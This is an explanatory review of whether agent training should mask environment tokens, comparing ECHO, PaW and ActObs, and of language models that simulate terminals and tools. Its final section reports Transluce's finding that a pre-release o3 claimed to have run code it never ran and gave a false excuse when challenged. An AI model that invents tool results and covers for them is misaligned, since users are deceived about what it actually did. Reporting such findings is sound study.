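During pretraining, the loss covers program output because scraped text has no labels showing which tokens a program printed. Developers who fine-tune an agent do have such labels. A program called a harness passes the agent's commands to a terminal, browser or game and adds the replies to the transcript, so it knows where every token came from. Developers can therefore choose which tokens count toward the loss, and most count only the agent's own. A loss mask records this choice:

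```
text                           source     loss mask
pytest -q                      agent      1
1 failed, 11 passed            program    0
sed -i 's/<=/</' filter.py     agent      1
pytest -q                      agent      1
12 passed                      program    0
```

Here the agent runs a project's tests, changes `<=` to `<` in one file and runs the tests again. The tokens marked 0 stay in the transcript, and the model reads them when it chooses its next command. Training on the `sed` command also adjusts how the model interprets the test report above it. The mask only removes the training signal for predicting the report itself.

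### Reasons for the mask

When an agent is deployed, the harness stops the model at the end of each command, runs the command and inserts the real output, so the model never writes the output itself. Training the model to predict that output therefore seems to use capacity on a skill it won't need.

Program output is also long and contains many unpredictable details, such as random identifiers. It made up about 45% of the tokens in the terminal sessions that Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) used for *Don't Mask the Environment*. If every token counted equally, almost half the training signal would come from text the agent didn't write. Zhang and colleagues report that published methods for fine-tuning agents on recorded sessions usually mask program output.

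Mistakes in the mask are easy to miss. They raise no error, and the loss can still fall because much program output is easy to predict. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, has one chapter on masking tool calls correctly and another called "The Masking Bug That Silently Kills SFT" (supervised fine-tuning).

The strongest reason for the mask comes from reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a score on its own attempts. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, the agent attempts the same task several times, and a program called a verifier gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the attempt's *advantage*. Training then makes the agent's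 tokens more probable in attempts with a positive advantage and less probable in attempts with a negative one, with a limit on how far one update can go.

If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. This happens 44% of the time for an agent that solves a task once in 20 attempts on average.

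The mathematics behind this method gives the environment's tokens no weight. The probability of a whole transcript is a product of policy terms, for the agent's commands, and dynamics terms, for the environment's replies. Training has to find out how this probability changes with the model's weights θ:

```
gradient of log p(transcript)
    = gradient of log π(a1 | h1) + gradient of log π(a2 | h2) + ...
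```

The dynamics terms drop out because changing the model's weights θ doesn't change how a terminal responds to a given command. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explicitly assumes that the environment's dynamics are independent of θ.

### Two ways to train on the same output

A developer who forgets the mask wrongly adds a term to this sum, which contains the model's own estimate of the reply multiplied by the attempt's advantage. In the example above, attempts that end with `12 passed` have a positive advantage, and attempts that end with `1 failed, 11 passed` usually have a negative one. Training would make the model more likely to predict passing tests, whatever the agent had done to the code, and less likely to predict accurate error messages, because they appeared in failed attempts. The same network chooses the commands, so the agent might then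 be too quick to assume that a fix had worked.

A supervised prediction loss on environment tokens makes every real terminal reply more probable, whether the attempt succeeded or failed, so the model's predictions move toward what the terminal does. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies the gradient that makes a token more probable.

| Training method | Agent's tokens | Environment's tokens |
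|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the usual mask | Advantage | 0 |
| GRPO with the mask missing | Advantage | Advantage |
| GRPO plus a prediction loss | Advantage | Zero or a positive number, the same for successes and failures at a task |

The argument from reinforcement learning therefore rules out the second row but not the third. Whether the third is useful depends on whether learning what commands do helps a model choose which ones to run.

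### Forerunners that treated behaviour as a sequence

Researchers faced the same choice when they began training transformers on records of robots and video games. Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues published in 2021, reads a sequence of states, actions and the reward still to come. When a user asks for a high reward, the model produces actions that usually went with high rewards in its training data. The researchers trained it to predict only the actions, and found no improvement when it also predicted states and rewards.

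Trajectory Transformer, by Michael Janner, Qiyang Li and Sergey Levine, appeared in the same year and predicted states, actions and rewards. This let it plan by generating several possible futures, including the environment's responses, and choosing actions from those with the highest predicted reward. Gato, which Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2022, was a single network for 604 tasks, including playing games, captioning images and controlling a robot arm. Its loss included text and actions but masked images and other observations.

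Trajectory Transformer used its predicted states to choose actions. The language-agent methods below also train on observations, but the finished agent never generates them. These methods are closer to an older idea in reinforcement learning, in which an agent predicts future images or rewards as a side task while it learns to act, which provides a training signal when rewards are rare.

### ECHO: predicting the terminal during reinforcement learning

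Shrivastava and three colleagues at Microsoft Research applied this idea to terminal agents in *ECHO* (2026). They kept GRPO on the agent's tokens and added a prediction loss on the terminal's:

```
loss = GRPO loss on the agent's tokens
       + w × average of −log p over the terminal's tokens
```

The weight w was 0.05. The training program already computes the model's predictions for the whole transcript, so the extra loss requires no additional attempts and almost no extra computation. Shrivastava and colleagues excluded from this loss the warnings that their harness adds when a command is malformed, because the model memorised them within about 60 training steps.

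The training set had 8,770 tasks, each with tests that determined the reward. The agent made 16 attempts at each task, and with the 8-billion-parameter model, often fewer than 15% succeeded. GRPO learns little from the failed attempts, whereas ECHO also learns from the terminal output they produced.

These transcripts avoid the selection and confounding that distort posted sessions, because the researchers keep all the attempts and the agent knows nothing about the machine beyond what the transcript shows.

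The main test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, each attempted five times. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded (pass@1) on this test and on 100 easier tasks like those in training. In the middle row, training started from an 8-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on about 15,000 sessions from a stronger agent.

| Starting model | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GRPO | Terminal-Bench 2.0, ECHO | Easier tasks, GRPO | Easier tasks, ECHO |
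|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.70% | 5.17% | 54.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with expert sessions | 7.64% | 7.87% | 63.5% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.17% | 10.79% | 60.3% | 65.0% |

The percentages on Terminal-Bench 2.0 come from 445 attempts. The smaller model's score nearly doubled, from 12 successes to 23. Shrivastava and colleagues give a standard error of about 1.5 points for each score, so this 2.5-point gap could easily be due to chance. The larger model's gain, from 23 successes to 48, is much harder to explain by chance. For the model that had learned from expert sessions, ECHO added one success, and the probability of solving a task within three attempts fell from 14.4% to 13.8%.

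The gains on the easier tasks are more consistent, at 5 to 10 points for every starting model. On these tasks, ECHO without expert sessions matched GRPO with them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it recovered half the benefit of the expert sessions. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the expert sessions teach both how terminals respond and how to plan, and that ECHO teaches only how terminals respond. This fits the results, though they didn't test it separately.

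Of the seven values tried for the weight, those from 0.01 to 0.05 worked well. At 0.1 the agent stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2 some runs collapsed into behaviour whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

The prediction loss doesn't directly reward an agent for choosing predictable commands, because its gradient treats the commands as fixed. The collapse more likely happened because both tasks share weights, and a strong prediction loss overwhelmed the reward signal.

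### Measuring what the agent learned about its environment

Shrivastava and colleagues checked whether ECHO had taught the model about terminals by measuring its cross-entropy, in nats, on terminal output alone. They used 2,168 sessions recorded from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, so the tested models had to predict the results of commands they hadn't chosen. A loss of 0.29 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of about 75% for the right token.

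| Test sessions | 8B before training | 8B after ECHO | 14B before training | 14B after ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks like those in training | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Mixed terminal tasks | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Harder terminal tasks | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

GRPO alone made the agents more successful but barely changed these figures, so an agent can improve a good deal without getting better at predicting terminal output.

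Cross-entropy on environment tokens is a direct measure that takes little compute, but it can fall for several reasons. The model may learn fixed output formats, learn to repeat file names from earlier in the session, or learn how output depends on what the last command did. The much larger fall on familiar tasks suggests that part of the gain is knowledge of what such tasks usually print. The other two rows, where the loss fell by about a fifth to a third, are better evidence of general knowledge about terminals.

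The loss on terminal output levelled off during training at 0.05 to 0.10 nats, which Shrivastava and colleagues describe as the irreducible entropy of real output. A plateau can't show that the remaining loss is irreducible, because some of it could come from calculations the network hasn't learned to do.

A better test would measure whether the model's prediction depends on the command. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built one for *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*. They took a situation from a text game, ran several actions from it, and asked the model which of eight replies belonged to the action the agent chose. All the replies look like the game's normal output, so knowing the format doesn't help, and random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28% before reinforcement learning, 22% after GRPO, and 42% after training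 with their prediction loss.

### Improving without a reward

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested whether the prediction loss alone could improve an agent. They took their best 8-billion-parameter model, switched off GRPO, and trained it for up to 100 more steps. The agent still attempted tasks, but it learned only by predicting the terminal's output, with no feedback on whether it had succeeded.

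Success rose by 3.8 points on tasks like those in the original training. On three unfamiliar sets, it rose by 10 points from about 11% on Python tasks, rose by 5.2 points on mixed terminal tasks, and fell by 3.9 points on harder terminal tasks. For these three sets, the researchers kept only attempts in which every command was well formed, because otherwise the agent mostly learned to predict error messages from its own malformed commands.

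They suspect that the Python tasks worked best because Python's output points to what the agent should change next. An error report, for example, identifies the line that failed. Much of the shell work on the harder tasks instead changes files and settings that the terminal doesn't print, so a model trained only on printed text gets little information about those changes.

These results are suggestive but easy to overrate. The researchers report the best change they saw for each set, which favours lucky measurements, and they estimate the uncertainty on a 100-task average at roughly 2.5 points. The 10-point gain is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but it came from a model that had already been trained with rewards for 500 steps, so it doesn't show that an agent could learn to act from prediction alone.

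### PaW: discounting what nobody could predict

Lu and colleagues tried plain cross-entropy on observations in two simpler environments and found that it lowered success rates. In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks through text commands, such as cleaning an object and putting it away. In WebShop, it searches an online shop for a product that fits a description. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO alone solved 70.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 60.6% of WebShop tasks. With cross-entropy as the added prediction loss, it solved 68.5% and 57.2%.

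They blame random details in the observations. Each WebShop product has an identifier such as `B07DKGJR74`, and the model gave one token in that string a probability of about one in a trillion. Cross-entropy trains hardest on such tokens. Their method, PaW (for policy and world modelling), replaces cross-entropy with a loss of 1 − p per token, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It also ignores any token with p above 0.2. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the model's score for the correct token.

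| Probability of the right token | Cross-entropy | PaW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

PaW trains mainly on tokens the model already considers somewhat likely, and stops training on a token once the model gives it a 20% probability. That threshold is low for a simulator. Unlike cross-entropy, the loss also doesn't push the model's probabilities toward the true ones. It suits a side task meant to improve the agent's decisions.

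Lu and colleagues examined 1,000 of the least probable tokens in WebShop observations to see what the loss was discounting. They classed 81% as surface noise, mostly product identifiers, and only 0.2% as critical to the task. That sample covers only the least probable of the tokens that PaW discounts. Of 500 tokens just above the 0.2 limit, 79% were identifiers, numbers or prices. An agent may need a price to choose a product, even though no model could predict it before seeing the page, so a token that is useless as a prediction target can still be essential information.

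PaW also skips the quarter of steps where the agent was most certain of its action, and it gives the prediction loss more weight on tasks the agent usually fails. With the full method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 77.9% on ALFWorld and 68.6% on WebShop. These scores are averages of three training runs, with standard deviations of about 3 to 5 points, so the gains of 8 points are probably real.

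PaW's gains shrink as the baseline improves. For a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, PaW added 3 points to GRPO and only 1 point to GIGPO, a related algorithm that also assigns credit to individual steps. On questions that require a search engine, it added 1 to 3 points. The largest gain was on WebShop, where a small Llama model's success rate rose from 4.0% with GRPO alone to 62.2%. Because the model rarely succeeded at first, it had few rewards to learn from, and the prediction loss was most of its training signal. After some training, it succeeded often enough for GRPO to work.

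Lu and colleagues also tested whether any extra text would have helped as much. When they paired each action with the reply to a different action, ALFWorld success was 72.2%. With random tokens as the targets, it was 69.8%, about the same as with GRPO alone. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the real link between an action and its result, at least in this environment.

*Model What Matters* (2026) takes selection further and trains only on the parts of each observation that are useful for later decisions. This makes sense for a long web page, but someone has to decide in advance what is useful. *ObsSpec* (2026) avoids the competition between the two tasks by training a separate model on the environment's tokens, while the agent learns from the same attempts in the usual way. Unlike PaW and ECHO, it needs a second model during training.

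### ActObs: removing the mask before reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, changed an earlier stage. They fine-tuned models on 50,000 terminal sessions recorded from DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model, and counted both kinds of token:

```
loss = − [ sum of log p(agent's tokens)
           + w × sum of log p(terminal's tokens) ]
       / [ number of agent's tokens + w × number of terminal's tokens ]
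```

With w = 0 this is the usual masked loss. Their method, ActObs, uses w = 1, so every token counts equally. They then trained both versions with ordinary GRPO, which has no prediction loss, and with ECHO. The table gives results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with 16 attempts per task, so pass@16 is the share of the 89 tasks that a model solved at least once.

| Fine-tuning loss | Reinforcement learning | 4B pass@1 | 4B pass@16 | 8B pass@1 | 8B pass@16 |
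|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's tokens only | None | 4.5% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 24.7% |
| All tokens (ActObs) | None | 4.4% | 18.0% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Agent's tokens only | GRPO | 5.6% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| All tokens (ActObs) | GRPO | 7.2% | 19.1% | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| Agent's tokens only | ECHO | 5.9% | 18.0% | 9.6% | 25.8% |
| All tokens (ActObs) | ECHO | 5.9% | 20.2% | 11.4% | 24.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, the two losses gave almost the same results at 4 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues call the 8-billion-parameter models closely matched too, although ActObs was 1.3 points behind at pass@1. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, ActObs was ahead on both measures at 4 billion parameters. At 8 billion, it was still behind at pass@1 but solved 24 tasks at least once, compared with 21 for the other loss.

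On a separate set of 225 code-editing problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with ActObs followed by GRPO solved 13.9% on the first attempt, compared with 9.7% for the usual loss. At 8 billion parameters, the scores were 14.2% and 12.7%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern at 8 billion parameters to the variety of the agent's commands. After GRPO, the ActObs model spread its probability over more options, mainly in the later parts of a command, such as file paths and settings. In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine, which could not boot with the default 128 megabytes of memory. In its successful attempt, the ActObs model changed one setting at a time and eventually tried more memory. The other models kept launching the machine in nearly the same way. More variety helps when someone can run the agent 16 times and check which attempt worked, but a user who gets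 one attempt may prefer the more predictable agent.

Extra randomness alone doesn't produce the benefit. When the researchers raised the ordinary model's sampling temperature until its commands were just as varied, its scores changed by at most 0.7 points and it solved no additional task.

They also varied w from 0 to 1. As w increased, the larger model's chance of solving a task within eight attempts after GRPO rose steadily from 21.0% to 23.6%, while pass@1 fell from 12.3% to 11.0%. This trend makes the trade-off more credible than a single comparison would. However, the reported uncertainties cover only random variation between attempts, not differences between training runs. PaW's three runs differed by several points on another benchmark, so a gap of one to three points between single runs is weak evidence.

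### Does the model have to learn the right consequences?

Zhang and colleagues ran several controls to find out why the extra loss mattered. A model trained only on terminal output solved no tasks because it had never practised writing commands. A model trained on commands and then on output alone also solved none, so the later training had destroyed its ability to act. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar collapse when acting and predicting output are trained in separate stages, and adds a little next-observation training during reinforcement learning to prevent it.

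*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* also illustrates how much the context matters. Its prompt for this extra training includes only the previous observation and the latest action. In its example, the agent goes to a desk and finds a credit card and a key chain. The prompt would leave out any earlier visit to the desk, so the model can only guess the objects or memorise them.

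In another control, Zhang and colleagues replaced the terminal's replies with replies from other sessions. Pass@1 after fine-tuning was 3.7%, compared with 7.9% for ActObs, which used the real replies. Using server logs unrelated to the commands also gave 7.9%. Fine-tuning seems to suffer when the replies show false consequences of the commands, but not when they are obviously unrelated text.

ActObs shows its advantage after GRPO, but the tables have no GRPO results for the models trained on mismatched replies or unrelated logs. The gain could therefore come from learning what commands do, or from any extra text keeping fine-tuning from narrowing the model's choices. Training on mismatched replies also made the commands more varied, so variety can increase without correct knowledge. PaW's shuffled test is better evidence because it covers the reinforcement learning itself. *Does Learning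 to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) includes the same kind of control, with a teacher model that sees either the real next observation or a mismatched one.

Zhang and colleagues' gradient measurements partly explain this. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradients from the agent's tokens and the terminal's tokens pointed in much the same direction. Within 10 to 20 of the 781 steps, they became unrelated, and learning to write commands no longer taught the model to predict output. By the end, the model trained only on commands predicted terminal output worse than it had before fine-tuning. ActObs prevented this loss, but that doesn't show that the preserved knowledge is what helped the agent later.

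### Where the results conflict

ECHO looks much weaker in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues than in its own paper. With an 8-billion-parameter model and the usual fine-tuning, ECHO's pass@1 was 9.6%, compared with 12.3% for plain GRPO. Its pass@16 was higher, at 25.8% against 23.6%, a difference of only two tasks. After fine-tuning with ActObs, ECHO had the higher pass@1 and plain GRPO had the higher pass@16.

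The two sets of results are less contradictory than they seem, because the models started from different points. ECHO's large gains on Terminal-Bench 2.0 came from models that hadn't learned from expert sessions. All of Zhang and colleagues' models had, and the ECHO paper also found almost no gain from that starting point. The weight may have mattered too. Zhang and colleagues used 0.05. The ECHO paper reports using 0.05 in all its experiments, but its appendix lists 0.02 for the model trained on expert sessions. Zhang and colleagues also ran 135 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 500 in the ECHO paper.

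The weight could also explain part of the disagreement about cross-entropy. ECHO collapsed at a weight of 0.2, while PaW's weight depends on how often the agent succeeds and approaches 1 on tasks the agent always fails. The two losses aren't on exactly the same scale, but Lu and colleagues may have weighted cross-entropy far too heavily when they found it harmful. They didn't report a test with a weight as small as ECHO's. Noise is still a plausible cause, since a page of WebShop results has more random text than most terminal output.

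Results also differ on whether reinforcement learning damages a model's knowledge of its environment. Shrivastava and colleagues found that GRPO barely changed the loss on terminal output. Lu and colleagues found that GRPO made their model worse at predicting ALFWorld. Its score on a 256-question multiple-choice test fell from 28% to 22%, a difference of about 15 answers that could be partly chance. Their model, at 1.5 billion parameters, was also much smaller than Shrivastava's. The damage that Zhang and colleagues measured came from fine-tuning on the agent's tokens, before any reinforcement learning. Together these results make some loss of predictive ability likely when training covers only actions, but they don't show how common or serious it is.

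Some of the differences between the papers are as large as the effects they report. Both terminal papers tested the original Qwen3-8B on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but they used different time limits and context lengths, and one measured a pass@1 of 1.6% and the other 2.7%. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the time limit, ActObs with GRPO rose from 11.0% to 12.6%, and the ordinary version from 12.3% to 14.0%.

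The evidence that training on environment tokens helps is strongest for small models that seldom succeed. The prediction loss gives them a training signal that the reward does not, and the gains on ALFWorld, WebShop and ECHO's easier tasks are reasonably convincing. Models that start from good expert sessions gain less. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) groups ECHO, PaW and the method from *Model What Matters* because all three predict the next observation only as an extra loss when training the policy. In the other methods it compares, the agent consults predicted observations when it acts, so these methods depend much more on accurate predictions.

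None of the agents trained in these three papers had more than 14 billion parameters, and the best of them failed almost nine in ten single attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The gain from training on environment tokens could shrink or grow with model size. A larger model may already predict what most commands do, which would leave less to gain, but ECHO's largest gain on that benchmark came from its largest model.

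Meta trained its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model to predict about half of its environment's responses, but didn't compare it with a version that masked them all. Companies that sell the strongest agents publish little about their loss masks, so outsiders can't tell whether they follow the convention of masking environment tokens.

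## Language models standing in for the environment

ECHO and ActObs train agents to predict terminal output, but the agents still act in a real terminal. Researchers have also replaced the environment with a language model, which generates the replies to the agent's actions.

In an informal test in December 2022, Jonas Degrave, a researcher at DeepMind, told the newly released ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal and reply only with what the terminal would print. ChatGPT listed directories, created a file and later displayed its contents. It also gave the correct output for a short Python program that finds the first ten prime numbers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now pretending to be a Linux machine* suggests that it learned to do this from Linux manuals and logs of real shell sessions.

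Degrave showed that ChatGPT, a general chatbot, can keep a short session consistent, including a file that exists only in the conversation. The primes it returned are weak evidence that it can execute code, since it could have memorised them. It also answered in about 10 seconds, while the inefficient program took about 30 on Degrave's own computer, which suggests it used a shortcut. Many of its replies had no right answer because there was no real computer, so any plausible list of files would do.

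### Changes in a text game

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested GPT-4 on 31 text games about science and everyday life, in which a program computes the correct result of each action. They recorded every object's properties before and after each action. GPT-4 received the current state, an action and, in most tests, the game's rules, and had to write the next state. For example, when a player turns on a sink with a cup in it, the action changes the sink from off to on, and then the game fills the cup.

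| What GPT-4 had to predict | Best accuracy when something changed |
|---|---|
| The direct effect of the action | 77.1% |
| What the game then did by itself | 49.7% |
| Both in one step | 59.9% |

The last figure is higher than the middle one probably because many actions have only a direct effect. GPT-4 relied heavily on the game's rules. Without them, its best score on the changes the game makes on its own fell to 24.4%. Its errors clustered on properties that require arithmetic or everyday knowledge, such as temperatures and camera settings. It also predicted changes when nothing should have changed, and in those cases it got the whole state right at most 73.9% of the time.

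Four of the researchers tried the task on the five games where GPT-4 did worst, and averaged 80%. Because they had chosen the questions so that GPT-4 would get about half right, the comparison mainly shows that people can do the task.

Wang and colleagues point out that a simulator with 59.9% accuracy per step has less than a 1% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that every step changes something.

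### Replaying a simulated run in the real environment

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested newer models and also trained small ones as simulators. Besides ALFWorld and WebShop, they used SciWorld (simple science tasks), TextWorld (a text adventure) and StableToolBench (replies from online services). The table shows how often a model's prediction exactly matched the environment's reply. The first column gives the best result from any large model shown three examples, and the second gives the result from a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on recorded interactions.

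| Environment | Best large model, three examples | Fine-tuned 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 48.9% |

These results support Zhu's view that general pretraining gives a model some knowledge of how environments behave, and that training on interaction records makes it much better at predicting the effects of actions. The two near-perfect scores come from the environments where the simulator received a full description of the starting state. In the others, it had to guess some details it wasn't given. TextWorld's score also slightly understates the simulator's accuracy, because the game can describe the same situation in different words.

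Li and colleagues then had seven agents attempt tasks inside the fine-tuned simulator and replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. An agent that relied on something the simulator had made up would probably fail on replay.

| Average success rate | Working in the real environment | Working in the simulator | Simulated run replayed for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
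| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

Simulated runs were nearly as useful as real ones in the first two environments, but on WebShop agents' success fell by about a third. A shop's search results depend on its catalogue, which the simulator has no access to. When the researchers started GPT-4o's runs with real search results, its success on replay rose from 56% of the level it reached in the real environment to nearly 100%.

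The averages hide some large failures. GPT-4o-mini won every simulated game of TextWorld, but only 69% of its runs worked when replayed in the real game. The replay test is also lenient, because a simulator's error doesn't affect the result if the agent never relies on it.

The simulator, trained on GPT-4o's runs, was less reliable for weaker agents, which try actions that GPT-4o seldom would. For SciWorld, Li and colleagues compared a simulator trained on 4,000 of GPT-4o's runs with one trained on 1,000 runs from each of four agents. The mixed data raised the replayed success rate of GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, from 6% to 10%, compared with 13% in the real environment. The numbers are small, but they fit the pattern from Othello and Manhattan, where models trained on records of purposeful behavior did badly after unusual moves.

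A simulator can also help an agent avoid a mistake it can't undo. Buying a product ends a WebShop task, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the purchase first and keep shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With up to two checks per task, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose by 15.6 points and the other six agents' by 1 to 6 points. Allowing 50 checks was often no better than two. A long series of simulated purchases leaves the agent with a history unlike anything in normal shopping, and its behaviour can drift.

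### Testing agents with emulated tools

Developers can't safely use real accounts to test whether an agent would send money to the wrong person or delete the wrong files. Yangjun Ruan, Honghua Dong and colleagues built ToolEmu in 2023 to test for such mistakes. A language model reads a description of each tool and writes the replies the tool would give, and a second model judges whether the agent did anything dangerous. One version of the emulator sets up situations in which the agent is likely to go wrong. The first benchmark had 144 test cases covering 36 sets of tools.

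Human raters judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found could really happen. That is accurate enough for finding problems to investigate, but not for taking the failure rates literally. The safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, and if the same share of its failures were valid, the rate would drop to about 16%. The raters checked only the failures that ToolEmu reported, and an emulator that makes a tool look more forgiving than it is could hide others.

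### Training agents in a simulated environment

Projects such as *EnvSimBench* (2026) have begun to measure whether models simulate environments well enough to train agents, a question the paper describes as having had surprisingly little scrutiny. *EnvSimBench* gives the model the current state and the code behind each action, so success on this benchmark doesn't show that a model can simulate a tool whose workings it has to guess. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) reports that open models trained without access to real tools, on replies written by another language model, beat GPT-4o on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, and came close to OpenAI's o4-mini.

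The most detailed results are in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. The Qwen Team trained models to simulate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines and phone apps, and tested them on 2,170 replies from real environments. A language model graded each prediction against the real reply, requiring an exact match where the history determined the content, such as a file the agent had just written, but accepting any plausible value for a process number or a timestamp. This roughly separates predictable content from the randomness that sets the entropy floor. The larger of the two models scored 58.7 out of 100, up from 54.7 before this training, while GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. No model scored above 38 on search results.

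The Qwen Team then trained agents inside these simulations and tested them on real tools. The table gives success rates for a 35-billion-parameter agent on two sets of tasks that involve many tool calls.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None in the simulator | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| In the simulator | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| In the simulator, with instructions for each task | 36.1% | 33.8% |

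Plain simulation had almost no effect, which the Qwen Team attributes to the simulator lacking information about the environment. The instructions described hidden details, such as the contents of a database, and also told the simulator to return errors or incomplete results, so these results can't separate the value of accurate information from that of harder practice.

For search, the Qwen Team used 1,000 invented worlds. In one, a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029 combined real brand names with models that don't exist. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to search. Invented worlds also avoid the risk that an agent trained with an imitation of a real search engine will later treat the simulator's made-up facts as true.

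The agent trained this way scored 50.3 on WideSearch, a test in which agents compile tables from the real web, up from 34.0. An agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 in the same early stage of training. The difference may partly reflect the simulation's design, which was meant to be harder than real search. Its search results deliberately left out full answers, so the agent learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 per task to 4.0. The agent trained on live search went down to 1.5, because real search results often contained enough information. Agents learn habits that suit their simulator, so they would also adapt to its accidental errors.

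The quality of the simulator matters too. In 4,000 simulated office and computing tasks, training with the Qwen Team's simulator raised agents' scores on two real benchmarks by 4.3 and 7.1 points. With a general-purpose model as the simulator, the scores changed by 1.3 and −0.1 points.

These scores all come from real environments, so the gains carried over from simulation. But training in simulation doesn't always save work. Li and colleagues found that 1,000 successful simulated runs taught an agent SciWorld about as well as 1,000 real ones, but they had trained the simulator on 40,000 real runs. Simulation saves work only when one simulator can produce far more practice runs than it was trained on, or can cover tasks for which nobody has built an environment.

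### Predicting the result of one's own call

Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025), in *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, trained one model both to call tools and to predict what its calls would return. Their method, DyMo (dynamics modelling), is meant for actions that an agent can't keep retrying until one works, such as payments. The model writes several possible calls, predicts the result of each, and sends only the one it rates most likely to succeed.

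Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logs from a benchmark of tool calls. Each log contained a request, a call and the message the benchmark returned. The model learned to predict whether the message would report success or an error. It was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing the more common outcome. Learning to predict results also made it better at recognising requests that none of its tools could satisfy, raising its score on those from 58.1% to 76.3%, but it became somewhat worse at noticing when a tool was relevant.

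After further training with reinforcement learning, the model produced the correct call 84.3% of the time with one candidate and 88.4% when it chose from 64. Guo and colleagues also let it refuse when it predicted that none of its candidates would work. With 64 candidates, it refused 13.3% of requests, and around 94.5% of its remaining calls were correct. By rough arithmetic, it then handled about 82% of all requests correctly, compared with 88% when it always answered, so it would have got about half of the refused requests right. Refusing that often may be worthwhile when a call makes a payment, but not when it fetches a weather forecast.

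The word "dynamics" overstates what DyMo's model learned, because the messages came from the benchmark's checker, which often compares a call with the one the request required. If a user asks for a flight to Oslo and the agent books one to Lisbon, a real booking system will report success because it has no access to the user's request, whereas a checker will report an error. The model has therefore mainly learned to grade its own calls against the user's goal, which a tool's reply usually doesn't depend on. Guo and colleagues tested only single calls, and took the training logs from the same benchmark as the tests.

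*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a case closer to real simulation, in which the Qwen Team trained an agent to predict what environments return. The predictions it made in its reasoning during terminal tasks matched the real reply 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9% before training. In one task, a mail server rejected a message because it didn't recognise the recipient. Before training, the agent predicted that changing the delivery route would fix this, and kept adjusting routes until it ran out of time. After training, it predicted that the server would check the recipient before any routes, so it added the address to the list of recipients. The agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 33.3% to 39.6% after training.

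Even the trained agent's predictions were wrong more than a fifth of the time. These errors do little harm as long as the agent then sees the real result.

### Results that no tool returned

A model that can write plausible tool output can also present it to a user as real. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. In these tests, the model had no tool for running code but often claimed to have run some. When a user asked for a large random prime number, the model gave a number that was not prime and said it had tested the number in Python. When the user objected, the model blamed a copying mistake. In another conversation, it said it had run a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

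Part of the explanation may be that o3 usually has tools. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the models use Python and other tools while they reason. A model trained mostly with Python available might describe its work the same way when Python is missing. Transluce also pointed out that the software discards o3's private reasoning after each answer. When a user asks how o3 got a result, the model no longer has access to that reasoning, and a plausible story is the easiest continuation.

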